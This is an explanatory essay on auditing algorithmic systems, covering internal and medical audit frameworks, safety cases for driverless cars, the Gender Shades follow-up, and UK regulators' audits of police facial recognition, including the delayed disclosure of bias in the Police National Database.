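Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for a company that wants to check a product against its own stated principles. It has five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | The product team's requirements and principles; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
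| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview records, first draft of the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist; model card (what the model is for and how well it performs); datasheet (where the data came from) |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
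| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

Managers then decide whether to release the product, and the auditors track whether the engineers make the repairs. The design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions.

One of the paper's invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Mapping reveals that the booth may exclude some autistic people, and people from cultures where the custom is not to smile in formal photographs. The datasheet shows that only about 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. The engineers could retrain the network on more varied faces. The product team could also make the smile trigger opt-in, which would help even if the network never improved.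 For a riskier product, such as software that screens families for child abuse, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

The procedure doesn't specify how well a system must perform to pass. Raji and colleagues ask how close a classifier's error rates for different groups have to be, and note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable risk. A company that sets its limit after seeing the results can pass almost any system. Raji and colleagues also warn that internal audits can turn into "reputation management", and that in industries such as aviation they are only one part of a wider system of required checks.

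### A medical audit that hospitals can carry out

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted the same five stages to medicine. A hospital usually can't change the software it buys, but it can change how staff use it. The steps for a hospital are:

1. **Scoping.** State what the software is for, what it should improve, and which outcomes must never happen. This produces an intended use statement and an intended impact statement.
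2. **Mapping.** Trace the patient's path from the scan to treatment, marking where an error could start and who might catch it. This produces a map of the pathway and a ranked list of risks.
3. **Artifact collection.** Gather the datasheets, the model's version and design, earlier evaluations, and a diagram of everything that happens to an image before the software reads it, including how staff discard unusable ones.
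4. **Testing.** Go through the errors one by one, compare subgroups, and try difficult or altered images. This produces the test results.
5. **Reflection.** Decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the software. This produces a summary report, a plan for reducing the risks and a plan for the next audit.

The paper's main example is a system for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, which was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. Looking through the errors, the auditor repeatedly found patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled these patients as a group, so the auditor labelled them all and found that the system was wrong in 50% of their cases. If such patients were 1% of the total, they would account for a fifth of all the errors.

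The proposed response was to monitor these cases and, if the weakness proved real, possibly exclude patients with deformed hips from the software's intended use. Exclusion only works if staff can spot the deformity before the software reads the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also warn that such exclusions can create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care.

Auditors rarely get to examine a model's code and parameters (white-box access). Liu and colleagues argue that submitting new images and seeing the outputs (black-box access) provides most of the same benefit. They give the training images a low priority, because errors on those images often have little to do with errors in use. A vendor therefore can't reasonably cite trade secrets to refuse an independent test.

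They also recommend considering a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance that everyone agrees on in advance. If the software falls below it, the hospital withdraws the software immediately, without a difficult debate first. But sudden withdrawal can harm patients too, for example if the hospital has come to rely on the software to get through its scans.

The paper leaves open who should carry out the audit. Few people have both the clinical and the computing skills, and standard medical training doesn't combine them. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that each imaging department appoint a suitably trained radiologist to audit the system regularly.

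### Safety cases for driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars can't test every situation their cars will meet. Many instead write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what such an argument should cover but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

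A small part of a safety case for the kind of crossing that led to the crash in Tempe might look like this:

- **Claim:** The car avoids people who walk across the road at night, away from a crosswalk.
  - **It detects them in time to stop.** Evidence: track tests with dummies in dark clothing, at every speed the car may drive.
  - **It predicts their path even if it is unsure what they are.** Evidence: replayed recordings in which testers change only the object's label.
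  - **If the software fails, something else prevents the collision.** Evidence: tests of a separate braking system, or of how quickly a safety driver responds.

Laying out the argument this way exposes unsupported steps. Uber's software could not have passed the test for the path prediction, and its last safeguard was a driver who was watching a television show.

People writing a safety case can also end up merely justifying what they already believe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

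To guard against this, UL 4600 lists hazards that the developer must consider and requires an assessor who is independent of the people who wrote the argument. It also calls for measurements that would show, once the car is on the road, that a claim is false. One example is the number of stopped school buses that a fleet passes illegally. If that number is above the limit assumed in the safety case, the developer has to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt. The assessor's independence still depends on who pays and on whether anyone can stop the launch. US federal law also doesn't require developers to follow the standard.

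### What happened after researchers named the vendors

The best-known evidence that an outside audit can change products comes from commercial face analysis. *Gender Shades* publicly named three companies whose gender classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested those companies' newer classifiers on the same photographs in August 2018, along with classifiers from two companies that the first audit had left out.

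| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions that narrowed the gap between groups. The two unnamed companies did worse than any of the three on darker-skinned women, which suggests that publicity mattered.

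The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the researchers would use, so part of their improvement may have been specific to that test. An audit of this kind also has no power over companies it doesn't name, or over customers who keep using an old version.

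### The UK regulator's audits of police forces

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, has audited several police forces that use facial recognition. Its first series, in 2025 and 2026, covered five forces and produced 107 recommendations. The forces accepted or partially accepted all of them, according to Local Government Lawyer. In November 2026 the ICO made another 29 recommendations to the Metropolitan Police.

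These numbers don't measure how well the software works, because the ICO audits compliance with data protection law. It asks whether a force has clear policies, trained staff and a lawful way of handling images, and whether the force itself checks its system for accuracy and bias. The National Physical Laboratory, by contrast, ran thousands of test searches. A force could follow every governance recommendation and still have software that makes too many false matches. A force may also accept a recommendation without carrying it out, so a follow-up audit is needed to establish whether it has.

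The scope also varied between forces. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that the Leicestershire audit covered only retrospective searches, because the force wasn't using live facial recognition at the time. Essex Police had already paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, so the auditors had none to watch. The force's list of deployments ends with the 77th, on 26 August 2025, and the ICO's audit took place that November, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*.

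The Essex pause is still a good example of a police force acting on evidence before a regulator told it to. The evaluations of its software also showed that a force could reduce false alerts by limiting the length of its watchlist, without changing the software. With 18,000 images on the watchlist, the software wrongly flagged about one face in 5,700. With 1,800, it wrongly flagged one in 57,000 and recognised just as many of the people it was meant to find.

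The ICO said that all forces should routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, its training data or the make-up of the watchlist. Most police forces in England and Wales have not had an ICO audit of this kind. According to POST, all 43 forces use retrospective searches, and 13 were using live facial recognition by March 2026.

### Who knew about the bias in the police database

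The bias in the Police National Database's face search software shows what can happen after an audit finds a problem and before anyone fixes it. The dates come mainly from government statements and documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests of the upgraded software find more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups |
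| Winter 2023 | The Home Office, working with police chiefs, commissions the National Physical Laboratory to test the software |
| March 2024 | The Home Office sees the laboratory's draft findings of bias |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias and then order a higher threshold, which they reverse a month later |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
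| October 2025 | The laboratory updates the report for publication |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report and opens a consultation on new laws |
| November 2026 | Police inspectors report that the algorithm is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities |

The public therefore learned of the problem at least 20 months after the Home Office did. The Home Office says police make around 25,000 searches a month, so at that rate they would have made about 500,000 in those 20 months. The Home Office had commissioned the test alongside work to greatly increase the number of searches.

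Jones, the policing minister, said officials explored the draft results with the laboratory and discussed the risks with policing experts. That explains some of the delay, since draft results can be wrong. But the Home Office could have told the regulator in confidence while that work went on. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

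Elected officials who oversee the police were harsher. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) said the failures had been known "for some time" without anyone telling the communities affected. They saw no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck rather than design.

The absence of known harm is weak evidence that a system is harmless. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. In response to a parliamentary question about the number of potential misidentifications, Jones gave no estimate and pointed to the coming inspection.

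In response to the findings, the Home Office and the police reissued training and guidance, revised their equality assessments, bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found weaknesses in how officers used the results, and also found custody photographs that the police should have deleted. Keeping these photographs adds to the harm that a biased algorithm can do, because people whose photographs should have been deleted can still come up as matches.

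The replacement has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should come into use that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says police forces will be able to roll it out "from next year". The earliest rollout date is therefore January 2027, almost three years after the draft findings.

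The Home Office has also strengthened its description of the replacement algorithm, although no new test has been published. In December 2025 it said the algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026 it was calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The earlier wording is closer to what the laboratory found because it shows that the result depends on the threshold.

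### What the law requires

Public bodies in Britain have to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased. The ruling requires police forces to look for bias but sets no maximum error rate.

The government now plans a dedicated law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single oversight body to replace several existing roles. The government also wants independent bias testing and a legal code of practice. If a police force refused to comply, the new body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop the force using the technology.

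William Webster, who holds an existing oversight role as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but says it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise to carry out audits. These questions will not be answered before the Police Reform Bill.

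The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed requirements for many of these systems, which it classes as high-risk. They include police face searches and most AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Providers must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs, make human oversight possible, achieve appropriate accuracy and monitor performance after sale. Two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police.

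The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as face identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle approval rules. The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions such as the search for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

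### Whether audits give false assurance

An audit with a narrow scope can be mistaken for general approval. Computer Weekly reports that after the ICO audited South Wales and Gwent police, a spokesman welcomed its "independent assurance" that the forces were complying with data protection law. He described the scope correctly, but many readers will have taken his statement as reassurance about the technology. The published summary gave only the priority of each recommendation and the type of facial recognition it concerned, so it wouldn't have helped them judge the technology.

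People can also overstate test results when they repeat them. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the Metropolitan Police claimed a 2023 study of its live facial recognition software had found no statistically significant bias, and that others have disputed this reading. An organisation can reduce this risk by publishing the full report, with the software version, the threshold and a list of what the auditor didn't examine.

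A more basic complaint is that organisations choose their own auditors and decide what to do with the results. Preston and colleagues wrote that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework".

The database case supports them only in part. The Home Office commissioned the test that exposed the bias, and outsiders could hardly have run it, since it needed custody photographs and the police version of the software. The laboratory found the problem and reported it. The failure came at the next step, when the people who received the findings could also decide who else would hear about them and when.

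A contract could remove that discretion, for example by requiring the laboratory to send any serious finding to the regulator within a week and the customer to publish the report within six months. Under those terms, the ICO would have known about the police database finding in the spring of 2024. Publishing a draft that contained mistakes could still mislead people, which is a reason to tell the regulator first and the public later.

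Each finding also needs a named person responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a test of whether the fix worked. Reissuing guidance to officers, for example, does not show that the problem has been fixed. If an organisation decides to accept a risk instead, as the police chiefs did when they restored the old threshold, someone should sign a record of the reasons. With such a record, a regulator could have asked the police chiefs why more leads justified more false matches of Black women.

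### When accuracy isn't the objection

Even a perfect audit of error rates can't show that a system ought to exist. Raji and colleagues compare the problem to a power station that generates electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. An engineer who checked only the electricity output would miss the pollution.

Microsoft's facial gender classifier, for example, was very accurate by 2018, but in 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw the feature, along with software that guessed people's emotions. Its reasons included concerns about privacy and potential discrimination, which better accuracy would not have resolved.

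The objection to live facial recognition is that the police scan everyone to find a few people. In the Croydon pilot, officers made about one arrest for every 2,700 faces scanned. Flawless software would still have scanned everyone else. Greater accuracy may even make the intrusion worse, because a system that never confuses two people can better follow one person around a city. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner says the technology conflicts directly with rights such as privacy and peaceful assembly, although he thinks good laws could limit the damage. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office in June 2026 with what they regard as the minimum protections.

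Where the police put the cameras also matters. More than half of London's deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher-than-average Black population, according to research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly. If that pattern continued, Black Londoners would be scanned more than others even with software that treated every face equally. If the police choose sites where they expect to find wanted people, they should publish the evidence for each choice.

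Supporters reply that the law already deals with these concerns. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a court found that the force's policy complies with human rights law and contains clear and effective safeguards. The government says its consultation found strong support for the technology, and it proposes to limit live use to places where officers believe wanted people could be.

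The judgment strongly counters the claim that the Metropolitan Police's policy is unlawful, but it doesn't decide whether Parliament should allow the practice or whether a particular deployment is worth the intrusion. People who agree on every error rate can still disagree on those questions because they weigh privacy and public safety differently. An auditor can help by reporting how many people the police scanned, whom they stopped and what they achieved, but elected representatives and courts have to decide what is acceptable.
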